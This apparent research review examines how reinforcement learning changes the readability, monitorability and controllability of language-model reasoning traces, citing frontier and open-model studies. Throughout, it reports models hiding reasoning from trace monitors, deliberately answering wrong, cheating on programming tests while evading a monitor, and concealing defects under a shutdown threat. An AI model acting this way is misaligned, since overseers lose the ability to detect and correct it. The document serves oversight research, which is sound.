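Researchers tested the framework by training models on two tasks with different pairs of rewards. The tasks were planting a backdoor in code and tracking a coin through a series of flips. Monitorability fell sharply when the rewards conflicted and stayed high otherwise. On the coin task, a penalty on length counted as conflicting, because the model had to abbreviate until a reader could no longer tell which state of the coin it meant. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimise, which may be why some earlier attempts to make models hide their reasoning failed.

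The coin result is the most relevant to readability because it shows that a length penalty, a very common kind of trace reward, can make traces ambiguous. The penalty may do much more harm on tasks where the model has to record many intermediate states than on tasks it can describe briefly. If so, its effect would grow as a developer moves to harder tasks, even if the penalty stays the same size.

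But the framework predicts monitorability, which can differ from readability. A reward for writing traces in verse, for example, would be orthogonal but would still make them harder to follow. The framework would also miss Redwood's scenario, in which a trace leaves out a power-seeking goal that plays no part in earning the outcome reward. Such a trace still describes all the reasoning the reward requires, so there is no conflict, yet the evidence of the goal disappears. Finally, the framework assumes that traces start out clear and stay clear unless rewards conflict. But Sullivan and Koller's Llama and Gemma models had no trace reward, and their traces were harder to follow than those of supervised models. The framework can help with judging an added trace reward, but it does not cover drift without one.

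### A checklist for judging a claimed trend

Each shape of curve has its own likely impostors, so the claimed shape determines what to look for first.

| Claimed shape | Other causes that would produce it |
|---|---|
| Steady decline | Traces keep getting longer; the set of correct answers includes ever harder questions; the training mix gets harder |
| Decline, then plateau | Length approaches its limit; the score is near its floor; the judge misses text late in long traces; a grader that saw the traces rewarded tidy ones |
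| Decline, then recovery | A supervised stage, a language reward or a length penalty began partway through; the judge changed; a new base model replaced the old one |
| Early improvement | RL repaired the faults of a distilled model or taught a base model to stop; traces got shorter |

The following questions apply to any of them.

1. Did the study measure readability, or something close to it such as monitorability or the number of language switches?
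2. Do the points come from checkpoints of one run? Points from different models or releases can support a trend across products, but not a claim about the amount of RL.
3. How long were the traces at each checkpoint, and does the change survive scoring by position? If the study reports only whole-trace averages and length changed by more than about a quarter, treat the cause as unknown.
4. Were the questions, temperature and output limit the same throughout?
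5. If only correct answers count, does the change hold on questions that both the early and the late checkpoint solved?
6. What had the starting model learned from, and did its traces already look unusual at step 0?
7. Does the plot mark every supervised stage, change of reward and change of training data?
8. Who chose the checkpoints, and did they choose before seeing the scores?
9. Did one fixed judge score all the traces in random order, and did it catch damage planted late in a long trace?
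10. Could any grader read the traces during training? A developer should be able to say what share of outputs this affected and what the grader was looking for.
11. Is the change larger than the difference between runs with different random seeds?
12. Has anyone read the traces? If a score fell by 20 points, a person comparing 20 early traces with 20 late ones on the same questions should be able to tell which are which.

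## What can be learned about frontier models whose traces are hidden

Outsiders can't answer most of those questions about a frontier model. To plot readability against the amount of RL for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a researcher would need raw traces from several checkpoints of one training run, and only OpenAI has them. Developers have published monitorability scores, controllability scores and a few sample passages, but no readability curve.

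### What users see instead of the trace

Guan and colleagues left Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 series and Anthropic's Claude 4 series out of their comparison of frontier models because those models return only summaries of their reasoning. Willison (2026) writes in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also send the trace itself in encrypted form, which the user's software can pass back to a model but can't read.

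Developers hide traces largely to prevent copying. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes traces as a prime target for people who train their own model on another company's outputs without permission. Traces show how a model works towards its answer, so they make good training examples. A model trained this way may have much of the original's ability without its safety measures. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), says OpenAI strengthened its protections again with GPT-6.2. Willison reports that outsiders nevertheless recovered some hidden traces in August 2026.

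### How a summary can hide unreadable text

A language model usually writes the summary by condensing a long trace into a few sentences, which can be clear even when the trace is hard to read. Suppose the delivery planner from earlier writes "hub B twice, slack folds, so 41 minus the ghost leg". The summary might be "Comparing two routes and subtracting the leg we don't need", which is easy to follow but relies on the summarising model's guess about what "ghost leg" means. The summary might instead be "Checking the total distance", which is just as clear but leaves out almost all of the reasoning.

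The invented scores below, out of 100, show what this does to a curve:

| | Early checkpoint | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw traces, steady decline | 92 | 70 | 45 |
| Raw traces, decline then recovery | 92 | 70 | 88 |
| Summaries, in both cases | 97 | 96 | 97 |

A judge that rates summaries of hidden traces measures the summarising model's writing, so it gives the same flat scores for two very different training runs. If the developer replaces the summarising model between releases, the scores may change even though the traces haven't.

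Outsiders can still check a model's answers and actions, and sometimes the number of tokens in its hidden trace. If the token count falls sharply while accuracy on the same questions holds steady, the model is probably doing more of its reasoning without writing it down. But outsiders can't tell from the token count whether the trace is plain English or gibberish.

### Two frontier runs that OpenAI tracked

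The best public evidence on how monitorability changes with more RL at frontier scale comes from a December 2025 study by Guan and colleagues, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises. The researchers built 13 evaluations covering 24 environments and tracked monitorability over the RL runs for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max.

Monitorability rose in the early steps of RL and then changed little. OpenAI concludes that RL at current frontier scales does not materially degrade monitorability, but cautions that it has only two data points and that much larger runs might degrade it. Without a compute figure for the runs, outsiders can't tell whether a later model had twice as much RL or a hundred times as much.

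OpenAI had reasons to expect a decline. Limits on reasoning length encourage a model to write less. A model may also earn reward more easily if it avoids lines of thought that tend to end in bad answers, even when no one grades the trace. The reason most relevant to readability is that noise in the updates could make the wording drift.

In a different experiment in the study, OpenAI trained a family of models spanning two orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, then gave each one RL on the same maths, science and coding tasks. The finding that a smaller model that thinks longer can be easier to monitor comes from this experiment. It varied pretraining compute, not the amount of RL, and OpenAI trained each model only once. The medium-sized model was well off the trend, which may be chance.

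Guan and colleagues argue that their tests implicitly account for strange wording, because the score should fall if odd text hides information the monitor needs. That is true, but the monitor often needs very little. In one of their samples, a model given a reason to fail a question writes "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." That line would reveal the model's intent even if the rest of a 5,000-token trace were gibberish.

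The monitor's score falls only if the garbling reaches the lines the monitor needs. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of bad behaviour and clears 95% of good behaviour, for a score of 0.76 (0.80 × 0.95). If the line it needs becomes unreadable in one trace in ten, it catches 72% and the score falls to 0.68. A drop of that size could easily go unnoticed in a noisy curve.

Some of the tests measure readability more directly than others. In the maths and physics tests, experts list every known way to solve a problem, and the monitor has to find one of them in a trace that reached the right answer. One trace that failed this test used the Chinese remainder theorem only vaguely, in text that Guan and colleagues call rather confusing. A decline on these tests during RL would be better evidence of worsening readability than a decline in the average over all 13 evaluations.

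The usual monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, may also interpret shorthand in other OpenAI models' traces that a person could not, so people may be unable to follow the text even if the curve is flat.

### Odd words in o3 and GPT-5

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that o3's traces used words such as "overshadow", "illusions" and "marinade" in places where their ordinary meanings made no sense. The GPT-5 fragment from METR, quoted near the beginning, is similar and also contains "illusions". The habit of using that word might have passed from one model to the next through training data, or the overlap might be a coincidence.

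These samples come from o3, one of the two models whose monitorability curves OpenAI published. Its traces contained strange words, but RL did not appreciably lower its monitorability score. Both can be true if the strange words mostly fell between the passages that a monitor needs, much as the nonsense did in the SPAR group's small models.

Estimating how often traces are garbled requires a random sample rather than examples that people picked because they were odd. If a researcher reads 300 randomly chosen traces and finds no garbled ones, the true share is probably below 1% (the 95% upper bound is about 3 divided by the sample size). For every checkpoint, a developer could publish the share of garbled traces, or the number of times "overshadow" appears per million tokens, without releasing any traces.

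### Controllability from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system cards now report controllability, which is how often a model follows instructions about its reasoning trace. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on more than 13,000 tasks with such instructions, according to the Indian newspaper Financial Express. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%.

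A rough calculation makes these figures easier to interpret. It assumes that a typical trace in this range has 50 sentences of 20 tokens, that the instruction is to avoid something, such as a certain word, and that the model is equally likely to break the instruction in each sentence.

| Model | Complied at about 1,000 tokens (reported) | Slips per sentence (implied) | Would comply at 2,500 tokens (implied) |
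|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 7.8% | 0.004% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 1.0% | 29% |

Cutting slips per sentence by about half is enough to produce the nearly tenfold rise from GPT-5.5 to Sol. The rise to Astra is proportionally smaller but reflects a bigger improvement, since slips per sentence fall by a factor of more than three.

The last column shows why these figures can't extend an earlier series. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking controlled 0.2% of its traces and GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.3%, but at a length of 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,500 tokens. Under the same assumptions, GPT-5.4's 0.3% would be about 10% at 1,000 tokens, far above GPT-5.5's 1.7%. Control could therefore have fallen between those two models, even though the combined figures rise smoothly from 0.2% to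 60.9% over five models. I wouldn't trust the 10% figure, because the assumptions are crude and the tasks may have changed, but it shows that the direction of the change depends on trace length.

Even the three comparable figures come from different releases rather than checkpoints of one run, and they average over many kinds of instruction. Van Deventer and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which controllability predicted whether a model would obscure its reasoning after training on documents about monitoring. This held for control over how sentences begin, but not for control over upper and lower case. A rise from 16.1% to 60.9% would be more worrying if it came mostly from the kinds of control that predict obscured reasoning.

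OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes evades monitors that read only its trace but does not seem able to conceal reasoning that a task requires. It also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading trace monitoring in some tests. Evasion is a different measurement from controllability, so GPT-6.2 can't be added to the table as a fourth point.

### Why Astra became harder to monitor

Astra was also less monitorable than earlier models in OpenAI's standard tests, which don't prompt the model to hide anything. *astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post that quotes the system card at length, attributes much of the difference to shorter traces, which give a monitor less to read. Monitorability stayed almost perfect in some tests and fell most in those involving destructive actions and health questions. OpenAI wrote that similar declines in future generations would probably make it significantly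 less confident that it could detect many forms of misaligned behaviour.

The cause is disputed. Tomek Korbak, lead author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* and then at OpenAI, attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture or direct pressure on the trace. *astra is hard to monitor* gives several objections, including that the decline was larger than the trend over earlier models would suggest and that Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth. This technique passes a token through some of the same layers more than once, so the model can do more work before it writes anything. OpenAI considers the effect of recurrent depth on monitorability minimal. The public can't test this claim directly, because OpenAI doesn't offer Astra with reasoning switched off.

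The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how long a maths problem, in human working time, Astra could solve without writing out any reasoning. Astra reached about 30 minutes, whereas the LessWrong post's estimate based on Astra's general ability was 5 to 9 minutes. AISI warned that the result may be too high because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training.

Outside researchers also complained that Astra reasons less in visible text. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report this kind of change.

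OpenAI's fullest answer so far is *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026), in which Wang, Pachocki and colleagues study controllability and how much a model can do without a trace as proxies for monitorability. They found that lower perplexity in the base model and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a trace, while RL and model-generated training data can increase controllability. They call the proxies imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

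Perplexity measures how well a base model predicts the next token, and lower values are better. OpenAI reports its logarithm. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives log-perplexities of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to solve open maths problems. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 40%, and the later model about 47%.

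A model that gets slightly better at predicting text can have less need for a trace. To predict what comes after "17 × 24 =", a model has to work out 408 internally. If a base model can do this for more problems, the reasoning model built on it needs written steps for fewer of them. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction, tend to be more capable without a trace, and calls on all frontier developers to publish this relationship for their own models.

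This could make traces more or less readable. Shorter traces have less room for loops and language switches, but a model that doesn't need its trace may write one that contains no reasoning, as Llama 3.2-3B did on futoshiki puzzles.

Pretraining progress also complicates comparisons between OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the company's chart as showing little change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and then a large improvement starting with GPT-5.3. Toby Ord suspects the shape is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges it used only a small amount of held-out data. If the chart is right, both runs in the December 2025 study come from the flat period, and the three models in the controllability series come from the period of rapid improvement. The finding that RL left monitorability roughly unchanged may not hold for stronger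 base models, and the rise in controllability across releases may be due as much to pretraining as to RL.

### Why open models moved the other way

*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, November 2026) reports that controllability rose during RL in Astra-class models. This seems to contradict the CoT-Control paper, in which controllability fell more than tenfold as open models underwent more RL. In March 2026, OpenAI had described the same downward trend and presented low controllability as reassuring. The November study measured controllability within training as well as between releases, so comparing different products can't fully explain the conflict.

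The training tasks are a likely explanation. Training on maths problems with checkable answers never rewards a model for obeying instructions about wording, so any such skill from earlier instruction tuning can fade. Frontier developers train on a much wider mix of tasks, many of which probably reward following instructions in the answer. The same weights produce both the answer and the trace, so the skill may carry over to the trace. In the runs by Xiong and colleagues, how much monitorability improved depended largely on the kind of training data, and whether controllability rises or falls could plausibly depend on it too.

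Wang, Pachocki and colleagues found that student models also became more controllable when fine-tuned on traces from a more controllable teacher. A developer that trains each model partly on its predecessor's outputs could pass controllability on and increase it with each generation. Some of Astra's 60.9% may therefore predate its own RL, just as the R1-distilled 1.5B model carried the effects of DeepSeek's RL.

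Trace length probably explains part of the difference, since RL lengthened the traces of many open models, while Astra writes relatively short ones. OpenAI's 750-to-1,250-token range removes much of this effect, but it introduces a difference in question difficulty. A model that usually writes long traces will write 1,000 tokens only on easy questions, while Astra may write that much on fairly hard ones. Harder questions lower controllability, so the comparison may understate how far Astra has moved.

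The starting point also matters, since GPT-5.5's controllability of 1.7% left almost no room for a decline. Controllability may fall in early RL, as the model loses its earlier instruction tuning, and rise later as the model becomes more capable. No published run is known to show both phases, and the open and frontier runs differ in too many other ways to be combined into one curve.

Another possible cause is pressure on the trace from graders that accidentally had access to it, but OpenAI denies that direct pressure caused the change in Astra.

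Training data seems the best explanation, because the November study reports that model-generated data can raise controllability, and because the explanation would be fairly easy to test. If Xiong and colleagues' checkpoints survive, someone could score controllability on traces of similar length from the maths-only runs and the instruction-following runs. If controllability fell in the maths-only runs and rose in the instruction-following runs, that would mean the amount of RL doesn't determine even the direction of the trend.

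Rising controllability does not prove that monitoring is failing. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the November study's tests, models with more control over their traces did no better at avoiding monitors. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* gives some contrary evidence. Models trained to take on plausibly harmless personas became less monitorable, although no one had trained them to conceal anything. Neither result concerns readability.

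### Claude, Gemini and models with visible traces

Claude models have had high controllability for longer than OpenAI's. In the CoT-Control study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 36.1%, the highest of the models tested, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.1%, according to The Decoder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the last Claude models to show its full trace, also had the lowest monitorability of the models Guan and colleagues compared in tests without tools. This fits the worry that monitorability falls as controllability rises, but one model is weak evidence.

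Control over the reasoning trace doesn't show a steady trend across later Claude models. In a comment on *reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, one of the CoT-Control researchers guessed that newer Claude models scored lower than 3.7 Sonnet because they had more outcome RL, and because Anthropic may have stopped putting pressure on the trace. *astra is hard to monitor* reproduces a more recent comparison in which Anthropic's Mythos models usually have more control than its Opus models, but the early Mythos Preview has more than the later Mythos 5.1 under the default prompt. It suggests that accidental training on traces may explain why Claude models had so much control. If so, a drop between two Claude releases might come from fixing that mistake rather than from more RL.

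draganover notes that Anthropic has published perplexity scores, which could help outsiders separate progress in pretraining from the effects of RL. Neither Anthropic nor Google seems to have published readability scores for successive checkpoints of a frontier run. Gemini's summaries give outsiders even less to work with than the system cards for OpenAI's models.

Some developers show full traces, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Outsiders can score those traces for readability and run most of OpenAI's monitorability tests on them, since Guan and colleagues released most of the datasets and the scoring code in April 2026. A researcher who does this for every release can at least notice a sudden change. To attribute the change to RL, the researcher would need the developer to say how much RL each model had, which base model it started from and whose outputs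 it learned from.

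## Measures meant to keep or restore readability

Besides scoring a model's traces, developers can train it to write them differently. The measures below target the trace itself, unlike the KL penalty. They include readable training examples, rewards for staying in one language and, more recently, rewards for traces that help predict the output. Most of the evidence on them is about accuracy, and few experiments tracked a measure's effect as RL continued.

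### How DeepSeek trained R1 after R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1*, which also appeared in *Nature* in 2025, suggests that R1-Zero's traces mixed English and Chinese because the base model had learned mostly from text in those two languages. To deal with the mixing and the poor readability, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on cold-start data, a few thousand readable worked examples.
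2. It ran RL with outcome rewards and a language-consistency reward.
3. It fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, including some 600,000 reasoning traces sampled mostly from the stage 2 model.
4. It ran another 1,700 steps of RL with the language reward. In the last 400 steps it added reward models that scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

To make the cold-start data, DeepSeek sampled several R1-Zero traces for each prompt. It kept those with correct answers and a readable format, using rules that detect repetition and mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more using their examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek also told the language model to translate each trace into the language of the question. The readable style therefore came from the annotators and the rewriting model rather than R1-Zero. R1 also writes "I" more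 often than R1-Zero, which tended to write "we" or avoid the first person.

DeepSeek reports accuracy after each stage but no readability score:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | R1 (stage 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese competition maths) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
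| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |

DeepSeek attributes the low maths and science scores after stage 1 to the small cold-start dataset. The final R1 scored higher than R1-Zero on AIME and programming but lower on CNMO and graduate science. These gaps don't measure the effect of readability on scores, because R1 also trained on different data and used 41,000 GPU-hours, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero.

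The comparison is just as unclear for readability. DeepSeek's notes on its settings describe both fine-tuning stages as starting from the base model. If so, R1's weights went through RL only in stage 4, and everything else it learned from RL came through filtered text. At 512 outputs per step, stage 4 produced about 870,000 outputs, a sixth of R1-Zero's total. R1's traces may be easier to read partly because its weights went through much less RL than R1-Zero's.

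### The language-consistency reward

In both RL stages, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of the trace's words that are in the target language:

$$R_{language} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

If the question is in English and a 1,000-word trace contains 30 Chinese words, the language reward is 0.97. DeepSeek adds this directly to the rest of the reward, in which a correct maths answer is worth 1, so a trace written entirely in the wrong language loses as much as a wrong answer does.

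The language reward stops mixing only if it outweighs the accuracy gained by mixing. In the earlier example of 16 outputs to one question, 75% of the outputs that switched languages were correct, compared with 50% of the others. If the outputs that switched are 10% Chinese, they earn on average 0.25 more reward for accuracy and 0.10 less for language, so RL still favours them. Once the model almost always solves the question in either style, the accuracy gain nearly disappears and RL favours outputs that don't switch.

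GRPO's advantage formula makes the language reward strong at that point. Suppose all 16 outputs are correct, 15 are entirely in English, and one is 5% Chinese. Their rewards differ by only 0.05, but dividing by the standard deviation gives the mixed output an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others +0.26. One stray word would have the same effect, because the division cancels the size of the difference. With outcome rewards alone, the model would learn nothing from this question. The language reward can therefore still train the model late in training, when more questions stop producing an outcome signal.

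DeepSeek tested the reward on its R1-distilled 7B model, which had trained on the same cold-start data. Language consistency gradually worsened over the RL steps without the reward but stayed stable with it. Maths scores were about the same in both runs, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. The test measures change over training, but only in the choice of language.

Other details of R1's training suggest that the language reward did not remove all unreadable text. The stage 2 model had been trained with both the cold-start data and the language reward, but DeepSeek found the traces it sampled from that model "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". It discarded those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks and used the rest for fine-tuning. During stage 4, traces often mixed languages again, particularly when the prompts were in several languages.

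### Language rewards in other recipes

*Magistral* describes how Mistral trained Magistral Medium with a language reward and no cold-start data. Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages. A small classifier then identified the language of the problem, the trace and the answer, ignoring formulas and code. If all three matched, the output earned an extra reward of 0.1, compared with 0.9 for a correct answer. The system prompt also included an instruction to think and answer in the user's language.

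The two rewards score the same text differently. The invented traces below all answer an English question. The entries for Mistral assume that its classifier labels a text by its main language.

| Trace | DeepSeek's reward (0 to 1) | Mistral's reward (0 or 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 words, 30 of them Chinese | 0.97 | Probably 0.1 |
| Entirely Chinese | 0 | 0 |
| "hub B twice, slack folds, so 41 minus the ghost leg" | 1 | 0.1 |

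The last row shows the main limit of any language reward, which is that it acts on the choice of language but not on odd wording within that language. The strange words in o3's traces, such as "marinade", are English, so the reward would not penalize them. A developer who tracks only language mixing could see no change in that measure while the English becomes harder to follow.

Mistral reports that Magistral followed the user's language with minimal switching, even in languages outside the six, and still reasoned well. Its ablation experiments vary the training domain, the batch size and the normalisation of advantages but not the language reward, so they don't show how the reward affected performance. On AIME 2024, Magistral Medium scored 73.6% in English and between 63.7% (Chinese) and 69.3% (Spanish) in the other six languages, reasoning in the language of the question. Mistral says the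 constraint on language may explain the lower scores, but also notes that the base model lost about as much on translated questions, so most of the gap may predate the reward.

### What it costs to reason in one language

In experiments, forcing a model to reason in a particular language has generally reduced its accuracy. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) reports this effect, and *Cross-lingual Collapse* found a similar trade-off during RL. Both papers study requests to reason in the user's chosen language, which is harder than staying in the language the model knows best.

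*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a case study on Japanese, names MAI-Thinking-1 and Magistral as reasoning models trained with a language-consistency reward. It says the reward was meant to stop both models from switching languages, not to make them reason in a particular one. On a biology question that the study's own Japanese-reasoning model and Qwen3 both answered correctly, the Japanese-reasoning model wrote a much shorter trace, probably because training had penalised outputs longer than 4,096 tokens. A difference in accuracy between two such models could therefore come from the length of their reasoning as well as its language.

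A more direct method restricts the model's output without changing its weights. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* blocked every token of a given language during generation, or forced a switch at a chosen position, and compared the results with unrestricted outputs. This isolates the effect of language, but the model has already learned to switch, so a drop in accuracy would probably overstate the loss in accuracy for a model that had a language reward from the start of RL and could adapt to it.

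The accuracy lost by discouraging language mixing may also depend on the kind of mixing. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) analysed more than 80,000 traces. Correct answers were more common when the reasoning was mainly in English, when switches preserved the meaning and when the languages were more evenly mixed. Dense switching was associated with wrong answers. These are correlations, and hard questions could cause both dense switching and mistakes. But if they partly reflect cause and effect, a reward that penalises every foreign word equally removes useful switches as well as harmful ones. Sullivan and Koller's theorem that a cap on drift also caps reward can't show how large such losses are.

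### Whether the effect of supervised examples wears off

Supervised examples can improve traces quickly without necessarily reducing accuracy. When Mistral trained its 24B model, fine-tuning on Magistral Medium's traces gave 65.4% on AIME 2024, RL alone gave 65.8%, and fine-tuning followed by RL gave 70.7%. On graduate science, RL alone scored slightly higher than the combination, 68.8% to 68.2%.

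It is less clear how long the effect on the traces lasts. In DeepSeek's 7B experiment, the model started RL after imitating readable, single-language traces, but its language consistency still declined without the language reward. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found a more lasting benefit from fine-tuning on a small set of worked solutions, after which SR rose during RL instead of falling. The two experiments measured different things, and the runs with worked solutions were short. Outcome reward may also have helped preserve the benefit of the worked solutions, because the fine-tuned models were more accurate and traces that help solve the problem earn reward, while keeping to one language earns nothing extra.

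If supervised stages alternate with RL stages, the curve could look like the teeth of a saw. Suppose a model starts at a readability of 92 out of 100, each RL stage lowers it by 8 points and each supervised stage restores 6. After three RL stages with a supervised stage between each pair, the scores are:

| Start | RL | Supervised | RL | Supervised | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 84 | 90 | 82 | 88 | 80 |

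A developer who scores the model only after supervised stages would report 90 and 88, although users would receive the model that scores 80. A readability score is most useful if the developer measures it at the end of the last RL stage and reports how long that stage was.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline that ends with on-policy distillation instead of the mixed RL stage used for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek first fine-tunes separate specialist models and trains each with GRPO on its own domain. The final model then writes outputs, and training moves its token probabilities towards those that a specialist gives for the same text. The final model can therefore pick up wording that the specialists developed during RL, even though it does no mixed RL itself. The specialists' RL also uses different length penalties for different reasoning modes, so a difference in readability between modes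 might come from the penalties and not from the amount of RL.

### Rewarding traces that predict the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, offer the clearest evidence that training can reverse damage to traces. They add a separate training stage after the usual ones, with no task reward, no labels and no monitor. The reward measures how much a trace helps the model predict its own output. For each question, the model writes $n$ traces, each followed by an output. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the model gives to output $i$ when it comes after trace $k$. Output $i$ then earns

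$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\ln\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1}+\dots+p_{in})/n}$$

where $L_i$ is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose there are four traces and the output is a single letter. The model gives that letter a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is $\ln(0.9/0.3) \approx 1.10$. If the letter had a probability of 0.9 after all four traces, the reward would be zero, because the trace makes no difference to the output.

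The method concentrates on the worst traces by capping the rewards for each question at their 75th percentile, so a trace that is already informative gains nothing by becoming more so. Anwar and colleagues also penalize the model if its outputs, given a trace, move too far from those of the model at the start of the stage. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward by inventing a private code, since the reward formula uses no reader other than the model itself.

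The limit holds the model to the word meanings it had at the start of the recovery stage, even if earlier RL had already changed them from ordinary English. If the delivery planner already uses "ghost leg" with a private meaning, the limit would tend to preserve that meaning.

Anwar and colleagues tested recovery on models that they had damaged in three ways:

- **Compression:** 200 steps of RL with a length penalty, on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. A judge model rated each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, and the score is the geometric mean of the two.
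- **Monitor pressure:** RL that taught Qwen2.5-7B to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor that read its traces.
- **Documents about monitoring:** fine-tuning of GPT-OSS-120B on text that taught it to conceal product defects and described a monitor and the threat of shutdown. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning.

The recovered scores for compression below follow from the percentages of the loss that Anwar and colleagues report.

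| Damage | Measure | Original | Damaged | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Judge's score, graduate science | 3.79 | 3.48 | 3.66 |
| Compression | Judge's score, MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Compression | Judge's score, AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 3.69 |
| Monitor pressure | Cheating attempts caught | Not reported | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Documents about monitoring | Deceptive replies caught | 0%, from very few cases | 39.5% | 93.1% |

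In the compression experiment, recovery was partial, ranging from 24% of the loss on AIME to 56% on graduate science. The recovered model kept about 73% to 82% of the tokens that compression had saved, and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro and AIME stayed the same or improved. Controllability didn't meaningfully rise once trace length was accounted for.

In the compression run, the score on graduate science fell from 3.79 before compression to 3.62 after 100 steps and 3.48 after 200, a loss of 0.17 in the first hundred steps and 0.14 in the second. The decline also slowed on the other two benchmarks. Three points are too few to show whether the score would plateau. This RL used a length penalty, and the score combines legibility with coverage, which shorter traces tend to reduce.

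In the other two experiments, the model's behaviour changed along with its traces. After monitor pressure, 86.3% of Qwen's programs cheated and 11.2% solved the problem properly. After recovery, 26.6% cheated and 48.6% solved it properly. The monitor missed almost two thirds of the remaining cheats, but undetected cheats fell from about 85% to 17% of all outputs. Most of the gain in correct programs came from the model writing different traces. Given these new traces, the model before recovery would also have written correct code. Anwar and colleagues call this replacement, as opposed to revelation, in which the model keeps its behaviour and describes it openly. A better monitoring score after replacement is weak evidence of whether the old trace would have become readable.

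Dropping the limit on changed outputs raised the share of cheats caught to 54.5%, but the monitor also flagged 20.1% of honest programs, up from 3.9%. Only 20.7% of the programs were proper solutions and 10.7% were cheats, so the remaining two thirds presumably failed even the visible tests.

The method also helped models that no one had deliberately damaged. Two monitors read partial traces from an R1-distilled 7B model on three safety benchmarks and predicted whether each reply would be safe. The method raised their balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on safe and unsafe replies) by 3 to 11 points. One drawback was longer traces. On graduate science questions, undamaged GPT-OSS-120B went from 71 to 115 sentences per trace under the looser limit. The share of traces with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose only from 41.9% to 45.5%, well within the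 margin of error.

Anwar and colleagues didn't resume ordinary RL after their recovery stage, so it is unknown how long the gains would last, a question they leave for future work. None of the three kinds of damage came from outcome rewards alone. An earlier paper from the same group, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, comes closer to testing prevention. Its experiments added a similar reward during outcome RL, alongside a monitor's reward, to stop monitorability from falling. The paper also shows that monitoring requires a link between trace and output, but that the link is not sufficient, because the monitor may be unable to extract the information or may judge it badly.

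Other researchers reward the model more directly for being easy to monitor. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) compares RL that uses a monitor's verdict as the reward with two methods in which a model learns from its own outputs. Monitorability scores generally improved with all three methods, by amounts that varied with the model and the monitor, but the paper's two versions of the score sometimes disagreed on individual tasks. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which rewarding the model for a monitor's accuracy brought only limited and inconsistent gains. They suggest that a verdict of right or wrong gives the model little guidance about how to change its trace.

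### The objection to putting pressure on the trace

Many safety researchers oppose rewards that depend on the trace, because a model can learn to write traces that look good without changing what it does. For example, after Anwar and colleagues' damaged Qwen model was trained against a monitor, it cheated in 86.3% of its programs and was caught in 1.4% of those cases. A readable trace could then be worse than a garbled one, which at least shows the reader that something is wrong.

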